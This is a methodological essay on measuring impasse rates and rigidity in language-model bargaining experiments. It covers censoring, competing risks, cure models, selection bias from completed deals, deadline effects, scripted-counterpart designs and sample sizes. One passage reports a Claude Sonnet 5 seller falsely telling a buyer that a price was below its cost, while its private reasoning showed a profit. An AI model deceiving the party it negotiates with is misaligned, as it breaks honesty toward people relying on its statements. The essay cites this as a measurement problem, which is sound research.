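*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) provides a template for this kind of analysis, though not in bargaining. The researchers gave eight older language models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. Each of the 84,540 runs could last up to 20 steps, and they treated runs that reached the end as censored.

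Their data have one row for every step at which an agent still had to choose. They then fitted a logistic regression,

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *βX*

where *α*(*t*) is a separate baseline for each step and *X* stands for the model and the experimental conditions. In a bargaining study, each row would be a round in which a pair was still talking, and *X* would include the negotiator, the counterpart and the surplus.

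The regression has to let the difference between negotiators vary by round, because a single coefficient for each would misrepresent A and B. B's overall hazard is 32% in round 1, because 80% of its episodes can end in a deal and 40% of those do so in that round. As these episodes finish, immovable episodes make up more of those still running, and the hazard falls to 14% in round 5 and below 2% in round 10. The odds of agreement are 2.7 times as high for B as for A in round 1, but less than a tenth as high in round 10.

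### The Kaplan-Meier curve

A Kaplan-Meier curve plots the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened. At each step, the researcher multiplies the previous share by the proportion of remaining cases that get through the step without the event.

Cameron and Trivedi (2005) work through an example with John Kennan's data on 566 strikes in American manufacturing between 1968 and 1976. Ten strikes ended on the first day, so the survival curve drops to 98.2%. On the second day, 21 of the remaining 556 ended and 96.2% continued, so the curve drops to 98.2% × 96.2% = 94.5%.

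| End of day | Strikes still running | Share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 430 | 76% |
| 30 | 271 | 48% |
| 60 | 131 | 23% |
| 100 | 77 | 14% |
| 235 | 0 | 0% |

Kennan's data cover every strike until it ended. If he had stopped tracking each strike after 30 days and counted the unfinished ones as failures, he would have found an "impasse rate" of 48%.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is most useful when observation stops at different times for different negotiations. Suppose 200 negotiations begin and 40 reach a deal in round 1. A server error then cuts short 20 of the remaining 160, and 28 of the other 140 reach a deal in round 2. The estimate includes the 20 lost negotiations in round 1, where their outcome is known, and drops them afterwards. The estimated share without a deal is therefore 80% after round 1 and 80% × 80% = 64% after round 2. Counting the lost negotiations as impasses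 would give 66% after round 2, and leaving them out altogether would give 62%.

To draw the curve, a researcher needs to know in which round each episode ended and why. The interruptions must also be unrelated to how soon the parties would have agreed. *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* states this assumption formally as independence between the event time and the censoring time. Random server errors probably satisfy it, but a full context window may not, because it stops the pairs that argue at greatest length.

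If every episode has the same cap and nothing else interrupts it, the curve's value at the cap equals the ordinary impasse rate. The earlier part of the curve still shows how quickly the pairs agreed, but the curve gives no information about what would have happened after the cap.

### Walking away is not running out of rounds

Once one side walks away, the pair can't agree unless the rules let them start again, whereas a pair stopped by the round cap might have agreed in the next round. Statisticians call agreement and walking away competing risks, because each prevents the other.

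Suppose that in each round A's pairs have a 15% chance of agreeing, a 5% chance that someone walks away and an 80% chance of continuing. After ten rounds, 67% have agreed, 22% have ended in a walk-away and 11% are still negotiating. The impasse rate with a ten-round cap is therefore 33%, but only a third of those impasses come from the cap. With unlimited rounds, 75% of pairs would agree and 25% would end in a walk-away, so extra time could raise the agreement rate by at most 8 percentage points.

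A Kaplan-Meier curve that treated the walk-aways as censored would apply to an imaginary task in which nobody can leave. It would put the agreement rate after ten rounds at 80% and predict that everyone would agree eventually.

The remedy is to calculate a cumulative incidence for each ending. For agreement, this is the sum over rounds of

(share of pairs still talking) × (probability of agreeing in this round)

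and the same calculation with the probability of walking away gives the share of breakdowns. At any cap, the two shares and the share still talking add up to 100%.

*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) gives a medical example of how the wrong method can suggest the wrong cause. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A model that treated those deaths as censored estimated that 87% of patients over 30 and 84% of younger patients would never relapse, which suggests that the older patients were slightly more likely to be cured. But the older patients were dying in remission at about twice the rate of the younger ones, and many of them never relapsed because they died first.

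Researchers could make a similar mistake in a negotiation study if counterparts often walked out on one of the models, because fewer episodes would show whether that model would still be refusing in round 10. They therefore need a record of who ended each episode, which Zhang and colleagues keep in TERMS-Bench. Agents' reasons for stopping can also change over time. In the marshmallow task, Bogdanov and colleagues classified 43% of agents' explanations for stopping early as impulse or craving, but only 16% of their explanations for stopping late. The most common reason for stopping late was weighing costs and benefits. Early and late walk-aways in bargaining may differ in a similar way.

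### Estimating the share that never agrees

B's episodes follow what medical statisticians call a mixture cure model. If *π* is the share of cases in which the event never happens and *S*(*t*) is the share of the other cases still waiting after round *t*, the overall share without the event is

*π* + (1 − *π*) × *S*(*t*)

For B, *π* is 0.2 and *S*(*t*) is 0.6^*t*. As rounds pass, the second term shrinks towards zero and the curve levels off at 20%. An estimate of *π* seems to measure immovability directly, but it requires a long horizon and many episodes still running near the end.

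A short cap can't reliably distinguish episodes that would never reach agreement from those that would reach it slowly. Suppose the immovable fifth of B's episodes actually had a 2% chance of agreement in each round. With a cap of 5 rounds, the impasse rate would be 24% instead of 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with 500 episodes. After 100 rounds, the rate would be under 3% instead of 20%.

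A curve that seems flat can also be misleading. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases in which the event always happened eventually, but the hazard rose and fell in waves. When observation ended while the hazard was low, the model estimated that about 55% of cases would never have the event. Formal tests supported both the plateau and the conclusion that observation had lasted long enough. With a longer observation period, the estimate was still 25%.

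Kennan's strike data also include a period when strikes ended at a lower rate. In Cameron and Trivedi's table, about 2.4% of the remaining strikes ended per day up to day 64. The rate fell to about 1% between days 65 and 97, then rose to 2.7% between days 98 and 150. Someone who stopped observing on day 97 might have concluded that many of the 85 remaining strikes would never end.

Deadline effects make this problem especially serious in bargaining. In the three-minute version of the reverse ultimatum game, a curve cut off 20 seconds before the deadline could look almost flat, even though most of the remaining pairs were about to settle.

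Some disputes never settle. In about 1% of the strikes Geraghty and Wiseman studied (11 strikes), the employer permanently replaced all the strikers. They could identify these cases because they knew how the strikes had ended. In an experiment that ends at a cap, the researcher has to infer the cases that would never settle from the shape of the curve.

Even a perfect curve leaves two explanations open. According to the paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extending survival curves, a population that includes a group with no chance of the event produces the same curve as one in which everyone's hazard falls towards zero. B's record could come from a mix of flexible and immovable episodes, or from episodes that all begin with a 32% chance of agreement and become steadily more deadlocked. The second pattern might have more to do with hostility growing during the talks than with a fixed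 disposition. Agreement times alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but offers and messages could help.

### Why completed deals give a biased picture

Researchers who study how negotiators concede often include only negotiations that ended in a deal. A cap on episode length removes slow pairs from this group, so the remaining pairs look quicker and more flexible than negotiators in general.

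With no cap, A takes 6.7 rounds on average to agree, and B takes 2.5 in the episodes where it agrees. With a cap of 5 rounds, the averages for completed deals are 2.7 and 2.1. The difference shrinks from 4.2 rounds to 0.6 because the cap removes A's slower deals.

Counting only completed deals also overstates how quickly negotiators concede. The six pairs in the linear model concede 3.5 points per round on average, but the three that finish within 8 rounds average 5. If the researcher raised the cap from 8 rounds to 30, the average among completed deals would fall to 3.5, and the negotiators would seem to have become more stubborn when given more time.

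Schweinsberg and colleagues found that 98 of the 1,015 studies they coded excluded impasses from the analysis. They recommend reporting the number of agreements and impasses in each condition, and describing outcomes with and without the impasses. If a theory predicts when impasses occur, they also recommend analysing agreement as a yes-or-no outcome.

When few episodes fail, the missing deals could change an agent's average share only slightly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely failed to agree in feasible episodes. If those failures had ended in deals that gave it anything from none to all of the surplus, its average share would be between 69.4% and 70.1%. GPT-4o-mini failed in nearly half of the feasible episodes, so under the same assumption its average could be anywhere between 19% and 67%.

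A statistical correction can narrow such a range. Schweinsberg and colleagues mention a study that used James Heckman's method, which jointly models whether a pair reaches a deal and on what terms. The method works best with a variable that affects whether the pair reaches a deal but not the terms. A random cap that the parties don't know about would be suitable, since it affects which pairs have time to finish but not what they offer each other.

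Geraghty and Wiseman also had a selection problem. Their source recorded wages before and after each strike, so they knew the size of the disputed wage change only when the change went through. This limited them to strikes for a raise that the workers won and strikes against a cut that the workers lost. Strikes for a raise were much more common, so a true success rate of 50% would have appeared as 71% in their sample. They corrected this by giving more weight to the failures, which they could do because they knew how many strikes of each kind there had been. But a researcher with only completed deals may not know how many slow negotiations are missing.

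Researchers can also analyse every offer in every episode, including those that failed. This gives a fair comparison of concessions in round 2, when nearly all pairs are still talking. But by round 8 many of the flexible pairs have settled, so a fall in the average concession may only mean that the slower pairs are left.

### When the cut-off changes the early rounds

The main objection to these methods is that they assume the cut-off does not affect how the negotiators behave. This is reasonable for a server error, but a known deadline can change behaviour from the first offer. A's impasse rate of 44% after five rounds of a 20-round game may therefore differ from its impasse rate under an announced cap of five rounds.

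Theories of strikes also include this kind of anticipation. In *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, the damage a strike can do changes at a known later date. The wage agreed in the first days is a weighted average of the wages that the present and later threats would each justify. If the change comes soon enough, the later threat largely determines even the earliest settlements.

To test for this, a researcher can run the same task under two caps and compare the hazards in the rounds they share. Suppose 400 pairs know they have 5 rounds and another 400 know they have 20:

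| Round | Hazard, cap of 5 | Hazard, cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 45% | 15% |

Data from the longer game imply an impasse rate of 44% at a cap of 5, but the actual rate in the shorter game is 26%. About 190 pairs in the short game and 210 in the long one are still bargaining in round 5, so the 30-point difference in that round is nearly seven times its standard error and can't plausibly be chance. It would not have shown up in a comparison of only the first three rounds. The equivalent test in the regression adds the cap as a variable and lets its effect differ by round. If the test shows no difference, the researcher should still report how large a difference could have gone undetected.

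Existing results suggest that the assumption often fails. In the department-head experiment, most pairs with a 90-second limit reached agreement, but few pairs with ten minutes did so in the first 90 seconds. If the deadline had not affected early behaviour, the two rates would have been about the same.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, GPT-5.1-chat-latest was more likely to accept offers of equal value to the recipient when the time limit was longer. The odds of acceptance were 3.4 times as high with a 300-second limit as with a 240-second limit, and 5 times as high with a 360-second limit. But this comparison pools offers from the whole negotiation, and longer negotiations contain more late offers, so it does not show whether the early hazards differed.

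If neither party knows the cap and nothing else in the task depends on it, the early hazards should be the same whatever the cap, apart from chance. One long experiment can then provide the impasse rate for every shorter hidden cap. TERMS-Bench does not meet these conditions, because its simulated counterpart's willingness to accept an offer depends on how many rounds remain.

A researcher also needs to know each pair's deadline, even if the pair settled long before it. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) examined salary arbitration in Major League Baseball, where a player and a team can settle before a hearing. The settlement hazard dipped after about two weeks but otherwise rose over time. The study lacked the scheduled hearing dates for cases that settled beforehand, so it could not align all the cases by the time left before the hearing.

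Lining up the hazards by time left before the deadline can be informative when the early hazards differ. If the hazards then match, the negotiators are probably timing their agreements to the deadline, and a longer horizon may mainly add waiting. The reverse ultimatum game seems close to this pattern, since players settled late under both deadlines and their impasse rates were similar.

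## Study designs that separate rigidity from the time limit

Experiments that vary the time limit make it easier to tell slow negotiators from immovable ones. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Who Should Know What?*, which tested ten language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Two copies of a model bargained over the price of one good, with a limit of two, four or six messages. In one condition the copies learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and in another they learned each other's exact valuations.

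With valuations unchanged, the extra information cut GPT-5.1's impasse rate from 30% to 7% under a four-message cap and Grok 4.7's from 20% to zero under a six-message cap. The deals became much more lopsided, so the lower rates may only mean that one side gave in more often. An experiment that varies the cap therefore has to keep the agents' information fixed. This experiment can't measure rigidity by itself, because every negotiation was feasible, the agents always saw how many messages remained, and each condition had only 30 negotiations per model.

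### A study with a scripted counterpart

In the design below, a language model (the agent) divides 100 points with a counterpart that follows a script. The counterpart opens each round with a demand, which falls by 5 points a round from 80 in round 1 to 60 in round 5, then stays at 60. It gets 60 if the talks fail, so it never accepts less. It accepts any counter-offer that gives it at least as much as it would demand next. The agent can accept, make a counter-offer or walk away, but in the last round it can only accept or refuse.

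| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Announced caps | 5, 10 or 20 rounds, with the number left shown at every turn |
| Hidden ending | 40 rounds, with no mention of a limit |
| Agent's disagreement payoff | 0, 30 or 45 points |
| Counterpart | The same script in every episode |
| Log | Every offer and raw reply, who ended the episode, and why |

From round 5, the agent can accept 40 points at any time. Compared with disagreement, accepting gains it 40 points if its disagreement payoff is 0, and 10 if the payoff is 30. With a payoff of 45, it would lose 5 points by accepting, and no division is acceptable to both sides, so those episodes are infeasible. Lee created feasible and infeasible episodes in a similar way, by listing all 1,440 possible contracts and changing only the minimum score each side should accept. The two sides' preferences among contracts stayed essentially the same.

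The counterpart's script depends on the round number but not on the cap. If the counterpart also reacted to the rounds remaining, as it does in TERMS-Bench, a shorter cap would change both parties' behavior. The scripted counterpart reaches its final position before the shortest cap, so an impasse in a feasible episode can't result from the counterpart conceding too slowly.

When the cap is hidden, one long run for each disagreement payoff gives the impasse rate for every shorter cap, but each announced cap needs its own episodes. A design with three announced caps and one hidden ending, each tested with three disagreement payoffs, has 12 conditions.

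Researchers should record why each dialogue ended and compare the causes separately for each pair of models. When Lee supplied a ready-made notation, two copies of GPT-5.4 nano reached the turn cap in 106 of 119 dialogues, while Claude Haiku paired with Qwen Flash never reached it in 118. The pooled rate for all three pairs Lee tested was 36%, which is far from the rate for either of these pairs.

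### Two probes at the cap

The first test is to let episodes continue after the cap has stopped them. The software can just continue if the agent did not know about the cap, but it has to announce extra rounds if the agent did. Announcing extra rounds differs from setting a longer limit at the start, because an agent that has just refused a supposedly final offer may now expect a better one. People might also stop believing deadlines in later episodes, but a language model has no memory of earlier episodes unless the software gives it a record of them.

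Software can also copy a stopped negotiation and continue it several times to estimate how likely a deal was from that point. Ali (2026) did something similar in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, returning to 36 saved negotiations and asking GPT-4.1 for four new final offers in each, with different information on display.

The second probe is to ask each party privately which offers it would still accept. With a scripted counterpart, only the agent needs to answer. The researcher can ask about possible divisions in steps of 5 points, then pick one at random and carry it out if the agent said yes. The agent should know this in advance so that it has a reason to answer honestly.

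The question has to be asked privately because public refusals can be tactical. Erdogan and colleagues print a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 told the buyer that $25 was below its cost, although it had correctly calculated a $2.60 profit in its private reasoning.

Private statements can also differ from actions. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 negotiations, although in 11 of them it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the price. A safeguard blocked these trades and the software recorded no deal, so blocked acceptances need a separate label.

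### What the results would mean

In the earlier example, A agrees with probability 0.15 in every round, while B never agrees in a fifth of episodes and agrees quickly in the rest. With a hidden cap of 10 rounds, both have an impasse rate of about 20%. In 330 episodes each, about 65 of A's and 68 of B's would reach the cap without a deal. If the researcher let those episodes continue for ten more rounds, about 52 of A's 65 would end in a deal, but only about 2 of B's 68 would.

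The table gives the patterns to look for in feasible episodes.

| Test | Rigidity | Horizon effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer announced cap | Impasse rate stays high | Impasse rate changes |
| Extra rounds after the cap | Few stopped episodes end in a deal | Many do |
| Private question after the cap | Agent refuses 40 points even if no deal pays 0 | Agent would accept 40 points or less |
| Announced instead of hidden ending | Little difference | Agreements cluster near the announced end |

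Results will often be mixed. If the impasse rate falls from 40% to 15% as the cap grows and then levels off, the horizon explains most of the original rate, and rigidity may explain the rest. A higher cap can also raise the impasse rate. In *Concession Bargaining*, the same people refused more often when they had more attempts, so that increase is a horizon effect too.

Comparing disagreement payoffs helps explain the remaining impasses. An agent that refuses 40 points when no deal is worth 30, but accepts them when no deal is worth 0, is responding to the stakes. An agent that refuses in both cases is more likely to be rigid. The infeasible episodes test for the opposite fault, accepting every offer. An agent with this fault would never reach an impasse in the feasible episodes, but in the infeasible ones it would accept 20 points in round 1, 25 fewer than it would get without a deal.

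### How many episodes to run

Suppose the true impasse rates under two caps are 25% and 35%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of episodes needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

With *p₁* = 0.25 and *p₂* = 0.35, the formula gives about 326 episodes per condition. A slightly more cautious version gives 329, so 330 is a reasonable target. The 12 conditions would then need 3,960 episodes for each model.

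Smaller differences take many more episodes to detect. Distinguishing an impasse rate of 25% from one of 30% takes about 1,250 episodes per condition. With 30 episodes per condition, as in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, the second rate would have to be about 60% for the same chance of detection.

Comparing how two models respond to the cap also takes more data. If one model's impasse rate rises from 25% to 35% under a shorter cap and another's stays at 25%, showing that the two respond differently takes about 620 episodes per condition.

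These figures assume that the episodes are independent, but repeats of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If a researcher runs 33 scenarios ten times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.1, the 330 episodes carry only as much information as about 174 independent ones. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* avoided this problem in its rule-based tests by using 350 different loads in each condition. It also gave every strategy the same loads and prices, which makes comparisons between them more precise.

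In the scripted study, the wording of the instructions and the order of the options could vary between scenarios, but every condition should then use the same set of wordings and orders.

### Rigidity measured from the offers

Offers contain more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so a measure based on them might seem to avoid the problem of the cap. The Concession-Rigidity Index in *LLM Rationalis?* does not. The method fits an S-shaped curve to a negotiator's offers,

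*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

where *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the curve moves from one level to another and is steepest in the middle. The parameter *b* sets how far the offers move in total, and *a*, the concession pace, sets how abruptly they do it. The parameters *c* and *d* shift the curve sideways and up or down. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| rounds, and the index is the share of the negotiation that falls outside it:

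CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

where *T* is the number of rounds. A value near 1 means that the negotiator made its concessions in a short burst.

With *a* at 0.6, the steep part lasts 2.2 rounds. The index is therefore 0.56 in a negotiation of 5 rounds and 0.78 in one of 10, although the pace of concession is the same. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.008 as a buyer came from negotiations that lasted 5 rounds on average, which implies a pace of about 0.27. At that pace, it would score about 0.5 over 10 rounds. An alternative version in the paper's appendix, which counts the time during which concessions run at 10% or more of their top speed, has the same problem. With *a* at 0.6 and the burst in the middle, it gives 0 for 5 rounds and about 0.39 for 10.

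The paper also describes the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its previous offer, but the formula measures something different. An agent that demands 80, 79, 78, 60, 59 and 58 concedes every turn, so that share is zero. The formula would still give it a high score because it makes most of its movement in one jump.

The formula also leaves out *b*, the distance the offers move. A seller who comes down by $100 can have the same score as one who comes down by $10,000. The index also can't score a seller who never moves, the clearest case of rigidity, because there is no pace to estimate.

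The time limit can also distort measures of single concessions. Zhang and colleagues flag an agent as rigid in a given round if its latest concession was below a set fraction of the price scale. An agent that spreads a 40-point concession evenly over 5 rounds gives up 10 points between offers, but over 20 rounds it gives up only about 2. With a threshold of 5 points, the same plan would count as rigid only under the 20-round limit.

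A better measure is the share of its available room that a party has given up by a particular round:

(opening demand − current demand) / (opening demand − reservation value)

If an agent opens at 80 and demands 65 in round 5, it has given up 19% of the distance between its opening demand and its disagreement payoff if that payoff is 0, and 30% if it is 30. The researcher should compare this share across caps both at the same round and with the same number of rounds left. The researcher should also report the opening demand, because an agent that opens with a moderate demand and holds it would otherwise look stubborn. Offers don't show what an agent would accept, so this measure complements the private question but can't replace it.

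### Which party caused the impasse

The Claude Sonnet 5 seller described above bargained with a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued the good at $26.60. The seller came down from $45 to $34, while the buyer went up from $23.30 to $26. In dollars, the seller conceded about four times as much, so counting only concessions would make the buyer look like the rigid one. But both of the seller's prices were more than the good was worth to the buyer, and at the end the seller refused $26, which would have given it a profit of $3.60.

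Ali's main experiment shows that blaming the party that votes no for an impasse can be misleading. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups choosing among four plans. One representative requested a plan, another made a single final offer, and all three voted. If any representative voted no, each group received its disagreement payoff.

In one game, the proposer would get 41 without a deal, and the other two representatives would get 42 each. One of them requested a plan that would have paid the proposer 51, the requester 58 and the third representative 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that paid them 77, 33 and 71, and the requester vetoed it. Another available plan would have paid the proposer 57 and still left the other two better off than no deal.

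Ali ran 60 such games twice, once with a display showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for one that helped everyone. It vetoed all 83 offers that would have made its group worse off, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. A voting record would show this representative repeatedly blocking deals, although it had requested an acceptable compromise every time and the proposer had not put it to a vote.

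The proposer may not have been rigid either. With the display, the number of games that ended in a deal good for everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60, so much of the failure seems to have come from the proposer not working out which offers could pass. Even with the display, the proposer did no better than chance, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The experiment used the same model in every role. Each game also allowed only one final offer, so the results can't show how many failed games a second offer would have saved.

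Automating one part of the interaction at a time can separate these causes. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a cooperation task in which ten copies of a model needed information from each other and lost nothing by sharing it. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a perfect strategy. This rose to 95% when software answered all requests automatically, but was 15% when the software only made the requests. The copies of o3 were able to do the work but did not share enough information. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, reaching 26% when the software answered requests and 86% when the software made them.

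In bargaining, the equivalent is to run two conditions. In the first, the agent can only accept or refuse scripted offers. In the second, it can only make offers to a counterpart with a fixed acceptance rule. An agent that does well in the first and badly in the second has trouble finding acceptable terms. An agent that refuses good offers in the first is more likely to be rigid.

A tournament can show whether an agent behaves the same way with different counterparts. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had fifteen agents play 1,049 games. One agent asked for money, and the other held $100 that its instructions told it to protect. Every agent met every other in both roles, so the researchers could split each result into

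average + requester's effect + holder's effect + effect of the particular matchup + noise

The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount paid, the requester's 2% and the matchup 3%. Without the most extreme agents, the holder's share fell to 22% and the requester's rose to 4%. If the outcome were the impasse rate instead, a rigid agent would have a high one against most counterparts and under every cap.

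The holders in this game had nothing to gain by paying, so their refusals are not evidence of rigidity. Sadab and colleagues could rank the holders fairly well from only twenty games, using how often each one refused the first request. That shortcut probably would not work for rigidity in ordinary bargaining, where a negotiator often has good reason to refuse a first offer.

Negotiating behavior can depend on the role and the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 on the Concession-Rigidity Index as a buyer but 0.58 as a seller in the same negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* traced some of the variation in how the two sides divided the surplus to its experimental design, and the sides' stated patience explained 90% of that portion. A study should therefore test each model in both roles, with several versions of the prompt, before attributing rigidity to the model.

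### When the deadline is real

Real negotiations have deadlines, which is a good reason to report the impasse rate at a stated horizon. A company whose purchasing system closes after ten rounds needs to know how often its agent will fail to reach a deal by then, whatever the cause. The freight study reports its agreement rate this way, as the share of negotiations that reached a deal within ten rounds.

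An impasse rate measured under one deadline does not establish that a model is rigid, because a trait like rigidity should also predict what happens under other deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, the same model's impasse rate was 96% under one kind of limit and at most 2% under another. Each figure is useful to someone who plans to use the model under that kind of limit, but neither is a general measure of its willingness to concede.

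A report of an impasse rate should therefore include the test conditions and the causes of the impasses. For example, it might state, "With 10 announced rounds, a disagreement payoff of 0 and a scripted counterpart, the agent failed to agree in 66 of 330 feasible episodes (20%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 25%). It reached the cap in 54 and walked away in 12. When the 54 capped episodes were extended, 43 ended in a deal within ten extra rounds." The report should also give the exact model version, the prompts, the results of infeasible episodes and the number of software failures. Sadab and colleagues, for instance, disclose that they scored 35 games with failed model calls as wins for the holder, and that excluding these games changes the holder's share of the variation only slightly, to 49%.

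The cause of an impasse also matters to a company that has to negotiate under a fixed deadline. If most episodes stopped at the cap soon reach a deal when allowed to continue, starting the talks earlier or reminding the agent of the time might be enough. If hardly any do, the company probably needs a different model or different instructions.
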